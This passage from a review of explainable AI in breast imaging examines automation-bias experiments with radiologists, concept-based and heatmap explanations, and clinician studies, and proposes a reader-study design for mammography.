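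The loss of accuracy also depends on how much the concepts leave out. Harmanani and colleagues ran the same comparison on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and accuracy fell from 85.7% without a bottleneck to 67.0% with one. Telling 200 species apart takes more detail than separating benign from malignant lesions, and the concepts evidently don't supply enough.

Leakage makes it harder to interpret a small AUC gap between a concept-based model and an unrestricted network. Ma and Gilhuijs's standard mass model came close to an unrestricted network in diagnostic AUC but predicted the concepts with an AUC of only 0.585, so it may have kept its accuracy by using information other than the concepts. A cleaner test would give the final stage only a radiologist's yes-or-no findings and compare its AUC with the unrestricted network's on the same images.

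## How radiologists respond to explained AI advice that is wrong

A radiologist who can see lines radiating from a mass can overrule a classifier that labels its margin circumscribed. Tests of the classifier alone can't show whether radiologists do so. The main obstacle to overruling the classifier is automation bias, which researchers have measured in mammography by having radiologists read images alongside wrong advice. Two of these experiments added explanations to the advice and had opposite results.

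### Wrong advice without explanations

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience made much more difference when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

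All 50 mammograms came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. Its 30% error rate in the second set could have made the radiologists warier than they would be with a product that is rarely wrong.

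Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial program that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases with the program six weeks later. The researchers had included 14 cancers that the program missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% (10 of the 14 cancers) unaided to 39% (five or six) with the program.

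The test set also included 14 cancer-free cases in which the program had marked something. Readers' median specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%, although following the marks would have led them to recall more of these women. One possible reason is that they recalled fewer women in general in the second round, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. Their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the program did mark would help to test this, because a general reluctance to recall would have lowered that too.

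Another possible reason is that low scores next to the program's marks reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the program placed three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on it when reading alone, and two did so with the program.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less searching on the cancers that the program missed, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 in the unaided round. The fixation rate fell by about 6% while median sensitivity fell by nearly half, so reduced searching probably explains only part of the loss. The readers had little experience with AI, and the study tested one vendor's program. The radiologist Paola Clauser warns in an editorial, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall,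 2026), that even experienced readers might not notice when a software update changes an AI system's performance, so she recommends regular local accuracy checks.

Wrong advice from a language model can have a similar effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents chose how to manage breast-imaging cases. They were right in 126 of 150 assessments (84.0%) with correct risk estimates and in 101 of 150 (67.3%) with deliberately wrong ones. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among residents early in their training.

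In comments published by RSNA, Dratsch suggested several ways to reduce automation bias, including showing users the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reasons. Users might learn some of this reasoning from the explanations given with each case.

### Explanations made by hand

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to give each breast in 15 mammograms a BI-RADS category, for a total of 2,760 decisions. The radiologists could click a button to see an AI suggestion, and they did so in 84% of cases. Of the 30 suggested categories, 22 were correct, six were off by one category and two were off by two. The correct categories came from the original double-read reports and a third reader, not from biopsies.

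The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to seven groups. Three of these groups tested explanations:

- one could see only the suggested categories;
- one could also open a heatmap;
- one could open a heatmap and a bar chart of the case's attributes.

The other four groups received both kinds of explanation. Three of them first watched a video that praised medical AI, warned about it, or did both, and the fourth watched no video.

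The researchers told participants that the AI was real, but no AI system produced the explanations. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps, colouring areas green, yellow or red in order of increasing probability of malignant tissue. The bar chart also came from a radiologist's judgement. It rated shape, margin, density, image uniformity, and the patient's age and genetic predisposition from −3 (suggests a benign finding) to 3 (suggests a malignant one), and the bars showed how much each attribute had supposedly influenced the suggestion.

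Across all seven groups, the radiologists assessed 78% of breasts correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups, or between the four groups in the video experiment. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor attitudes did much to overcome the influence of wrong suggestions.

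The experiment provides little evidence about the bar chart, because radiologists who had it opened it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. It provides more evidence about the heatmap, which they opened in 83% of cases where it was available. Participants took part online on their own screens, and more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

The way the researchers measured errors could also have hidden a benefit of the explanations. The mean error was 0.06 categories for radiologists with more AI experience and 0.05 for those with less. But 36% of all decisions were off by at least one category, so an average that ignored the direction of the errors would have been at least 0.36. The researchers must therefore have counted ratings that were too high as positive errors and ratings that were too low as negative ones. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half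 too low, so even a radiologist who followed all of them could have a mean error near zero. If the researchers compared the explanation groups in the same way, they could have missed a large difference.

Other results support their conclusion better. When radiologists underrated a breast, they had most often followed a suggestion that was too low, and these decisions were spread fairly evenly across the groups. Radiologists in every group also followed suggestions that were too high. Still, if the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 13 radiologists and 100 decisions on wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

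### Heatmaps that halved automation bias

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, found a much larger effect. (This is not the review of 14 mammography studies by Pesapane and colleagues.) Six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 examinations, half of them malignant, in three rounds at least a month apart. They read without AI in the first round, with an AI system's BI-RADS-like categories in the second, and with both the categories and Grad-CAM heatmaps in the third.

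The researchers shifted the AI's category by one step in 30% of the examinations without telling the radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists saw the category before making their decision in some readings and afterwards in others.

| When the AI's category appeared | Biased decisions without heatmaps | Biased decisions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
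| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The first row measures automation bias, and the second measures anchoring-related revision bias, in which a radiologist changes a correct first reading to match the wrong advice. The share of decisions with automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced radiologists. Among the most experienced, it started at 30.0%, and with heatmaps about one in six altered cases still led to a biased decision. Each experience level had only two radiologists, so these differences may reflect personal habits.

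The order of the rounds weakens the comparison. By the third round, the radiologists had read every examination twice and had spent a round with a system designed to be wrong in nearly a third of cases. Some may have noticed the errors and begun to trust it less, which would reduce both kinds of bias even without the heatmaps. Giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second round and the other half in the third would have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of experience.

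On the unaltered examinations, the radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% when they read alone and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. This suggests that they had not stopped using the AI altogether, although practice could also have raised their accuracy. Comparing the heatmap round with the second round would be more informative, because the radiologists had the AI's categories in both and only the heatmaps were new.

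#### Which network output the heatmaps explained

Changing a category by hand doesn't change the network, so a Grad-CAM heatmap from that network would still explain its original output. AuntMinnieEurope's report doesn't say whether the radiologists saw these heatmaps for the altered cases. If they did, the heatmaps may have revealed the alterations.

An experiment that alters the network's categories but keeps its heatmaps could overstate how much heatmaps help with real failures. If the network placed a mass in category 4 and the researchers changed this to category 3, the radiologist would see a red area over the mass next to a category that means a cancer risk of at most 2%, and might well look again. When the network itself misjudges a mass, the same faulty calculation produces both the category and the heatmap. The heatmap might then mark another part of the breast, and nothing on the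 screen would contradict the wrong category.

A heatmap that marks the true lesion could also make wrong advice more convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares textual and visual explanations in medical imaging, reports that explanations helped participants when the explanation and advice were both correct or both incorrect. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, the explanation misled participants into agreeing. If Pesapane and colleagues used the original heatmaps, many of their altered cases may have paired wrong advice with a correct explanation, yet bias fell in their study.

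The difference might arise because a red area over a mass seems to contradict a category that is too low but support one that is too high. Counting biased decisions separately for each direction of error would test this. A better experiment overall would use the network's own mistakes, each with the heatmap the network produced for it, as Taib and colleagues did with Lunit's mistakes and marks.

#### The adjusted odds ratio

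The study also reports an adjusted odds ratio for automation bias that doesn't follow from the counts. The odds of a biased decision were 0.57 (65/115) without heatmaps and 0.22 (32/148) with them, which gives an odds ratio of 0.38. If all the readings were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.23 to 0.62. The published odds ratio is 0.56, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.71. With 65 biased decisions without heatmaps, an odds ratio of 0.56 would correspond to about 43 with heatmaps, not 32.

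The published figure comes from a mixed-effects model, which can adjust for differences between readers and between cases. Such adjustments usually move an odds ratio further from 1, but here the adjusted figure is closer to 1 than the raw one. Its interval is also surprisingly narrow, about half as wide as the raw one on the logarithmic scale. Halving the width would normally require about four times as many readings. The analysis may have included other readings or used a different definition of bias. Both figures indicate less bias with heatmaps, but they differ on the size of the effect, and six radiologists are too few to determine it.

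### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

A larger experiment compared two kinds of explanation on chest X-rays rather than mammograms. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice was correct in six of the eight cases. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the abnormal area. Others saw a global explanation, an example image of the suggested diagnosis, much like the example masses that IAIA-BL uses.

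| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy, correct advice | Physicians' accuracy, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the abnormal area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Example image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians got better results with boxes than with example images when the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Every physician received one of the two explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether either was better than no explanation.

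The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, based on how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the advice. Physicians who saw boxes agreed faster, whether the advice was correct or wrong. The explanation type had no significant effect on how useful physicians said the advice was, so asking them about usefulness would not have revealed that they agreed faster.

In an experiment by Jabbour's team, explanations also did little to help clinicians using systematically biased models (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 61.7% with a biased model's predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

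The form of a written explanation may matter too. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) tested language-model advice on radiologists. Radiologists made the best diagnoses when the advice included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, though a familiar format for doctors, increased the risk that they would follow wrong suggestions.

### Trust and discrimination

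In these experiments, trust is how readily a radiologist accepts advice, and discrimination is how well the radiologist tells correct advice from wrong advice. An explanation can increase trust without improving discrimination, for example because a detailed display looks convincing whether or not the advice is right. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues list this among the ways explanations could backfire.

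Overall accuracy can't distinguish between the two because most advice from a good system is correct. In the invented example below, an AI gives correct advice on 900 examinations and wrong advice on 100. For simplicity, rejecting wrong advice always leads the radiologist to the right answer, and rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong one.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions out of 1,000 | d′ |
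|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 720 (80%) | 50 (50%) | 770 | 0.84 |
| Explanation that only increases trust | 810 (90%) | 67 (67%) | 843 | 0.84 |
| Explanation that improves discrimination | 720 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 800 | 1.68 |

The explanation that only increases trust gives the highest overall accuracy, but the radiologist accepts 17 more pieces of wrong advice than with no explanation. If some of these involve missed cancers, patients could be seriously harmed despite the higher accuracy.

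The last column gives d′, a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. A radiologist who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. In the second row, both shares rise but d′ stays the same.

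The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of d′ for three of the experiments, if correct answers after correct advice and wrong answers after wrong advice are both counted as agreement with the advice. Readers who answered wrongly after wrong advice had usually accepted it, but some may have made a different mistake, so the estimates may be too low.

| Experiment | Readers or explanation | Right after correct advice | Wrong after wrong advice | Estimated d′ |
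|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 80.2% | 0.0 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 75.2% | 0.2 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 54.5% | 0.8 |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | All groups | 78% | 72% | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Example image | 85.3% | 73.9% | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Box | 92.8% | 76.4% | 0.7 |

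The inexperienced readers' results are consistent with following the AI's suggestion four times in five, whether it was right or wrong. Differences in results between the experiments are hard to interpret because the tasks and the difficulty of the cases also differed.

On chest X-rays, physicians had a higher d′ with boxes than with example images, so boxes may have done more than increase trust. But the improvement came entirely from cases where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, physicians with boxes were no better at rejecting it and had a slightly higher error rate. A hospital that wants explanations to protect patients from the AI's mistakes therefore needs to check how often physicians accept wrong advice, as well as d′.

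Pesapane and colleagues measured how often radiologists followed altered categories. Judging whether the heatmaps helped radiologists tell correct categories from wrong ones also requires knowing how often they followed correct categories with and without heatmaps. They improved at this if, with heatmaps, they followed wrong categories half as often and correct ones as often as before, but if both rates fell, they may simply have become more sceptical.

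A radiologist who agrees with AI advice may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers can distinguish this from accepting the advice by recording the radiologist's decision before the advice appears. They can then count how often wrong advice changes a correct decision and how often correct advice fixes a wrong one. Pesapane and colleagues provide the first of these counts for the readings in which they showed the AI's category after the radiologist's own decision.

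In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI system. All three kinds of explanation, one of them based on high-level concepts, made them more willing to adopt the system. They also said the explanations helped them confirm or challenge its recommendations. These are the radiologists' own ratings, which don't show whether they challenged incorrect recommendations.

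### Concept-based explanations

As far as is known, none of these mammography experiments tested concept-based explanations from a working model. Taib and colleagues showed marked regions and scores, and Pesapane and colleagues showed heatmaps. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* examines the display of important image regions and the network's uncertainty. It was a smaller study, with four radiologists and 200 cropped mammograms.

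The bar chart in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues comes closest to a concept-based explanation, since it showed ratings of the findings' shape, margin and density. But a radiologist had made it by hand to imitate an AI explanation, and participants rarely looked at it. The experiment therefore can't show how radiologists would respond to a model that misreads a margin. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, nine radiologists could revise their breast ultrasound readings after seeing matched example images and their contribution scores. They saw the model's estimate of the cancer risk at the same time, so any change in their readings could have come from the estimate alone.

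If a model misnames a margin and therefore classifies a cancer as benign, a radiologist who checks the concept-based explanation can spot the error and reject the advice. But a model can also name every finding correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis, as Ma and Gilhuijs's corrected models sometimes did. *Fool Me Once?* suggests that a radiologist who checks the findings and agrees with all of them may then accept the wrong diagnosis too. To measure this risk, researchers could sort a real model's wrong diagnoses by whether the named findings were correct, and compare how often radiologists overrule each kind with and without the explanation.

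## What clinicians learn from concept-based explanations

A short search of PubMed and arXiv found no study that scored the decisions of breast radiologists reading mammograms with concept-based explanations, though a longer search might find one. The nearest evidence comes from studies of breast ultrasound, endoscopy, chest X-rays and skin lesions.

Some of these studies measured whether an expert agreed with the explanations, which kind of explanation clinicians preferred, or how much clinicians trusted the model. Clinicians can agree with, like and trust the explanation of a wrong prediction, so none of these outcomes shows whether they can judge a model's reliability. Two other outcomes, the accuracy of clinicians' own diagnoses and whether they notice when the model is wrong, are relevant to that question.

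### Breast ultrasound

*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called IBUS with eight radiologists. IBUS combines an ultrasound image with BI-RADS terms for the lesion's shape, margin and other properties, and returns a probability of malignancy. The radiologist supplies the terms, whereas a concept bottleneck model would name the findings itself. IBUS's explanation is a heatmap and the three most likely BI-RADS grades, which it takes from similar reference cases.

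The radiologists read 300 cases alone, then again with IBUS more than two weeks later. Their average sensitivity rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, and their specificity from 83.0% to 83.6%. The radiologists never saw the probability without the explanation, so the explanation may have contributed nothing to these gains. The grades were also a weak part of the explanation. In the wider test data, the top-ranked grade matched the reference 28.5% of the time, compared with 17% for a random guess among the six grades.

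With IBUS, the radiologists changed 237 of their BI-RADS grades. Zhong and colleagues write that 175 of these changes raised the grade of a malignant lesion, but the correct number appears to be 151. Their counts of 91 for junior radiologists and 60 for senior radiologists add up to 151, and the four kinds of change total 237 only if that number is used.

| | Grade raised | Grade lowered |
|---|---|---|
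| Malignant lesions | 151 | 15 |
| Benign lesions | 47 | 24 |

Of the 237 grade changes, 62 (26%) moved away from the final diagnosis. Some of these may have been reasonable, because benign lesions can look suspicious. Whenever the radiologists changed a grade, they thought the heatmap marked a clinically relevant region. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists used the system selectively and correctly. But that includes the 62 changes in the wrong direction, so judging a heatmap relevant didn't help to tell good changes from bad ones.

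A more promising result comes from comparing IBUS's two outputs, without involving the radiologists. Its grade and its probability of malignancy can contradict each other, for example when it assigns grade 2 (benign) but a probability above 0.5. After Zhong and colleagues excluded these cases, no malignant lesions remained in grade 2 and no benign ones in grade 5. Such contradictions may therefore help flag errors, though the researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that checking for them reduces errors in practice.

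### Gastroenterologists and an endoscopy model

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to five experienced gastroenterologists who knew something about machine learning. The questionnaire showed them explanations of a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. The network correctly classified 95% of test images from its own dataset and 88% of 100 images from other datasets.

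The gastroenterologists saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, separate CRP heatmaps for the concepts "polyp" and "instrument", and TCAV scores for both concepts. They also saw a map that grouped similar predictions around typical images (prototypes) and a matrix of the concepts that mattered for each prototype.

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CRP heatmaps | 2 | 0 | 3 |
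| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Prototype map | 4 (one only for model development) | 0 | 1 |
| Prototype-concept matrix | 4 (one only for model development) | 0 | 1 |

Four of the five clinicians wanted explanations, but all five gave different answers when asked which type they preferred. One wanted no explanations during procedures. Several found the CRP heatmaps too complicated for clinical use.

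These are the gastroenterologists' impressions and preferences. They didn't diagnose any images with the explanations, and the questionnaire didn't ask them to pick out wrong predictions. They did help identify a possible weakness. On the prototype map, polyps stained with blue dye formed their own group, and one participant remarked that such programs often struggle when a polyp's appearance changes during a procedure. Storås and colleagues think their network may have the same problem.

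The network in the study had probably also learned to associate instruments with normal images, a fault that the participants could easily have missed. According to the TCAV scores, instruments had no significant influence on the network, which makes medical sense because they appear in both normal and abnormal images. But the CRP heatmaps suggested that the network treated instruments as evidence for "normal". When the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. Some of the pasted instruments may also have hidden part of an abnormality.

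Three of the five participants liked the TCAV scores, which missed this shortcut, and two liked the CRP heatmaps, which pointed to it. A difference of one person is not statistically meaningful, but a hospital that chose an explanation method based on doctors' preferences could end up with one that misses a fault in the model.

### One radiologist's scores for chest X-ray explanations

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model for chest X-rays. It predicts 17 concepts, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart", and shows the two highest-scoring ones as its explanation. One radiologist with more than ten years' experience rated explanations from XpertXAI and five other methods on 60 X-rays, 40 of which showed cancer. The ratings ran from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant).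 XpertXAI received a 3 for all the healthy X-rays and most of the cancers, while three heatmap methods mostly received 0.

The outcome here is agreement with an expert, and the expert was one person. Rafferty and colleagues also used boxes that other radiologists had drawn on 921 X-rays, but only to test the heatmap methods. They compared XpertXAI's concepts with written radiology reports for 3,590 X-rays, and report an F1 score of 0.842. (The paper's F1 scores are higher than its precision and recall figures allow, so it probably averaged them in different ways.)

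Even a minimal explanation can get a high rating for relevance. The only concept for healthy X-rays is "unremarkable", which just repeats the diagnosis. A radiologist chose the concepts, and the paper's wording suggests that the same person rated the explanations. If so, the ratings partly measure agreement with that person's own list. An explanation could also score well despite an error. One from another concept-based model received a 2 for correctly naming a mass, although it also mentioned a consolidation that wasn't there.

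The ratings would be more informative about the model's reliability if Rafferty and colleagues had compared those for correct diagnoses with those for wrong ones. If explanations of wrong diagnoses had received clearly lower ratings, a radiologist might be able to use the explanations to spot the model's errors.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

The largest experiments with concept-based explanations come from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that labels the features of a skin lesion in dermatologists' terms and marks where they are. They added the labels because a heatmap can't show whether the model used a suspicious feature or something else in the same place, such as a ruler or a surgical skin mark.

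*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* included 116 clinicians. They were significantly more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system significantly more when the AI gave explanations than when it didn't. The study also assessed diagnostic accuracy, but its abstract reports significant increases only for confidence and trust, which could rise just as much when the model is wrong.

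A later experiment did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles twice, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). It went up for 34 of them, down for 20 and stayed the same for 22. With 16 images each, the average gain is less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

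Unlike the ultrasound study, this experiment compares AI with and without explanations. But all the dermatologists saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the gain may come from looking at the same images twice. The explanations may also have made them follow a mostly correct AI more often without making them any better at recognising its mistakes. Separate results for the images that the AI got wrong would help tell these possibilities apart.

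Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as greater mental effort. A dermatologist can make that effort and still accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI or reject a correct one.

The diagnoses may also have depended less on the features shown in the explanations than the dermatologists would have assumed. To improve accuracy on new images, the researchers gave the model an additional output layer for the diagnosis and trained it partly on images without annotated features. The diagnosis may therefore depend on information that the explanations don't show.

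### What Swedish breast radiologists want to know

*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a survey of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging from late 2021. Of the society's 105 members, 47 answered, and 22 of those had never used AI at work. Of the respondents, 25 said they would trust AI assessments of screening examinations to a high or somewhat high degree, and 18 were uncertain. The survey also asked what information would help them decide how much to trust an assessment.

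| Information | Radiologists it would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
|---|---|
| How the system continues to learn after its introduction | 39 (83%) |
| Which data it was trained on | 36 (77%) |
| How people labelled the training images | 35 (74%) |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 35 (74%) |
| Which professions took part in the development | 32 (68%) |
| What would have to be different in the image to change the score | 28 (60%) |
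| The code or algorithms | 17 (36%) |

A concept-based explanation could help show what caused a score and what would change it. The other items in the table concern the system as a whole, so no explanation of a single mammogram would provide them. The table omits accuracy because Högberg and colleagues assumed that radiologists would value figures such as sensitivity and specificity, and asked what else they wanted. The answers therefore don't mean that radiologists prefer explanations to accuracy figures.

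In their comments, several radiologists asked for documentation that the system performs at least as well as a radiologist, and for thorough tests on the mammography equipment at their own site. One wrote that "you need to test the system on your own material first". Others thought radiologists shouldn't have to examine such information once a system has been approved. One pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics and algorithms behind MRI images either.

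The survey measured what radiologists said they needed, and they may overestimate their own abilities. About two thirds of the Swedish radiologists (31 of 47) thought they were competent to evaluate whether an AI assessment was correct. In their comments, the radiologists mostly associated overconfidence in AI with inexperienced colleagues. Yet Taib and colleagues found that a program's mistakes misled even experienced British readers.

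### How often researchers test explanations with clinicians

Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Just over half (193) reported checking their explanations. Of these, 104 (28% of all studies) relied mainly on experts or users, and another 74 combined several methods, usually including expert feedback. The experts typically judged only whether an explanation seemed reasonable. Concept-based models were rare, as only seven studies were in the category that covers them along with prototype-based and causal designs.

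The review reports higher percentages for mammography, with 76.9% of studies checking their explanations and 61.5% doing so with experts. It includes 46 mammography studies, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of studies out of 46. Both percentages do fit a total of 26 studies (20 and 16 of them), so they may date from before Fotopoulos updated the search to include 2024.

These figures are compatible with the review by Pesapane and colleagues, in which none of the 14 mammography studies had tested its explanations on readers. An expert can call an explanation reasonable without using it to make a diagnosis, and the two reviews also selected their studies differently.

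Researchers who develop concept-based methods say the methods' effect on clinicians needs more study. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which audits explanations of retinal images, calls for reader studies of whether its explanations improve error detection. In mammography, Ma and Gilhuijs used software that had advance information about which concepts were wrong, and they recommend testing what happens when radiologists have to decide for themselves what to correct.

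### An experiment for mammography

Researchers could find out whether concept-based explanations help radiologists notice a model's mistakes by showing them the output of a real mammography model in three formats:

- a risk score with a recommendation to recall the woman or not;
- the same score and recommendation with a heatmap;
- the same score and recommendation with the named findings that influenced them most.

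The list of findings should be short, since the laypeople tested by Ramaswamy and colleagues had more trouble with longer ones.

Each radiologist would read 300 examinations once. For each examination, the radiologist would first decide without AI whether to recall the woman, and rate the likelihood of cancer from 0 to 100. The model's output would then appear in one of the three formats, and the radiologist would make a final decision. The initial decisions would show how well the radiologists read without AI, so the experiment wouldn't need a separate round to measure this. A Dutch study described in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) also collected both recall decisions and likelihood ratings, from 12 breast radiologists who all read the same 150 mammograms.

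Each radiologist would read 100 examinations in each format, and the researchers would rotate the formats among radiologists so that each examination appeared equally often in all three. No radiologist would read the same examination twice, which avoids the second-look problem in the melanoma experiment. The researchers should also randomise the case order separately for each reader, as in *Visualizing the Invisible* (2026), where six radiologists read 100 mammography cases in three display formats.

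Asking radiologists for a decision before showing them the AI output could make them less willing to change their minds, though the order made little difference in Pesapane and colleagues' heatmap experiment.

#### Which mistakes to include

The mistakes should be ones the model actually made. *ReCAP* (2026) points out that a model can misjudge a usually reliable concept in a particular image because of poor image quality, an artefact or an unusual form of the disease. Radiologists may find the same images difficult. If the researchers instead relabelled an obviously spiculated mass as circumscribed, the error would probably be too easy to spot.

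*ReCAP* warns that a correct diagnosis can rest on wrong findings. A wrong diagnosis can also follow from correct findings, so the test set should contain every combination of correct and wrong findings and diagnoses. Several radiologists who don't take part in the reading would first have to agree on the true findings.

| Model's recommendation | Named findings | Examinations | What radiologists might do |
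|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | At least one important error | 30 | Notice the error and reject the recommendation |
| Wrong | All correct | 30 | Check the findings, agree with them and accept the recommendation |
| Correct | At least one important error | 60 | Reject a correct recommendation |
| Correct | All correct | 180 | Accept the recommendation |

Of the 60 wrong recommendations, half should be missed cancers and half false alarms, although false alarms are far more common in actual screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, pooled results from studies of screening mammograms. At a high threshold for the commercial program Transpara, 10.77% of results were false positives and 0.12% were false negatives, apparently as shares of all examinations. That is about 90 false alarms for every missed cancer, so 60 errors in their usual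 proportions would include almost no missed cancers. To find 30 missed cancers, the researchers would need at least 200 confirmed cancers if the model caught 85% of them.

#### What to measure

The main outcome would be the share of wrong recommendations that radiologists follow in their final decisions when they see the score alone, compared with when they see the score and named findings. To calculate d′, the measure of discrimination, the researchers should also report how often radiologists follow correct recommendations.

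The researchers could measure error detection directly by asking the radiologists to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each recommendation is to be correct. The AUC of these ratings would show how well they separate correct recommendations from wrong ones. The researchers should also calculate the sensitivity and specificity of the final decisions by checking them against biopsies and at least two years of follow-up. They could record trust, preferences and reading time too, but these can't replace the other outcomes.

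#### How many radiologists

Suppose radiologists follow 50% of wrong recommendations when they see only the score, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with named findings. At the usual 5% significance level, this would take about 385 readings of wrong recommendations per format if the readings were independent. They aren't, because some radiologists are more trusting than others and some mistakes are easier to spot. Doubling the number to 770 is a rough allowance for this, which a pilot study could refine. Each radiologist reads 20 wrong recommendations per format, so the experiment needs 39 radiologists. This is more than a third of the Swedish society's members, so the researchers would probably have to recruit in several countries.

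By the same calculation, an experiment with only six radiologists, like the heatmap experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 24 percentage points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Even with 39 radiologists, the results for wrong recommendations with correct findings would be less precise, because there are only 30 such examinations. The experiment could reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 64% in how often radiologists follow these recommendations, but it might miss a smaller but still harmful rise.

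This design tests judgements about single examinations. Testing radiologists' opinions of the model as a whole would require separate groups, because everyone in the main experiment sees all three formats. Each group would see only one format, then estimate how many of 100 cancers the model would detect in dense breasts and how many of 100 it would detect in other breasts. The researchers would compare these estimates with the model's measured sensitivity for each breast type. If the estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups' averages would require about 36 radiologists per group.
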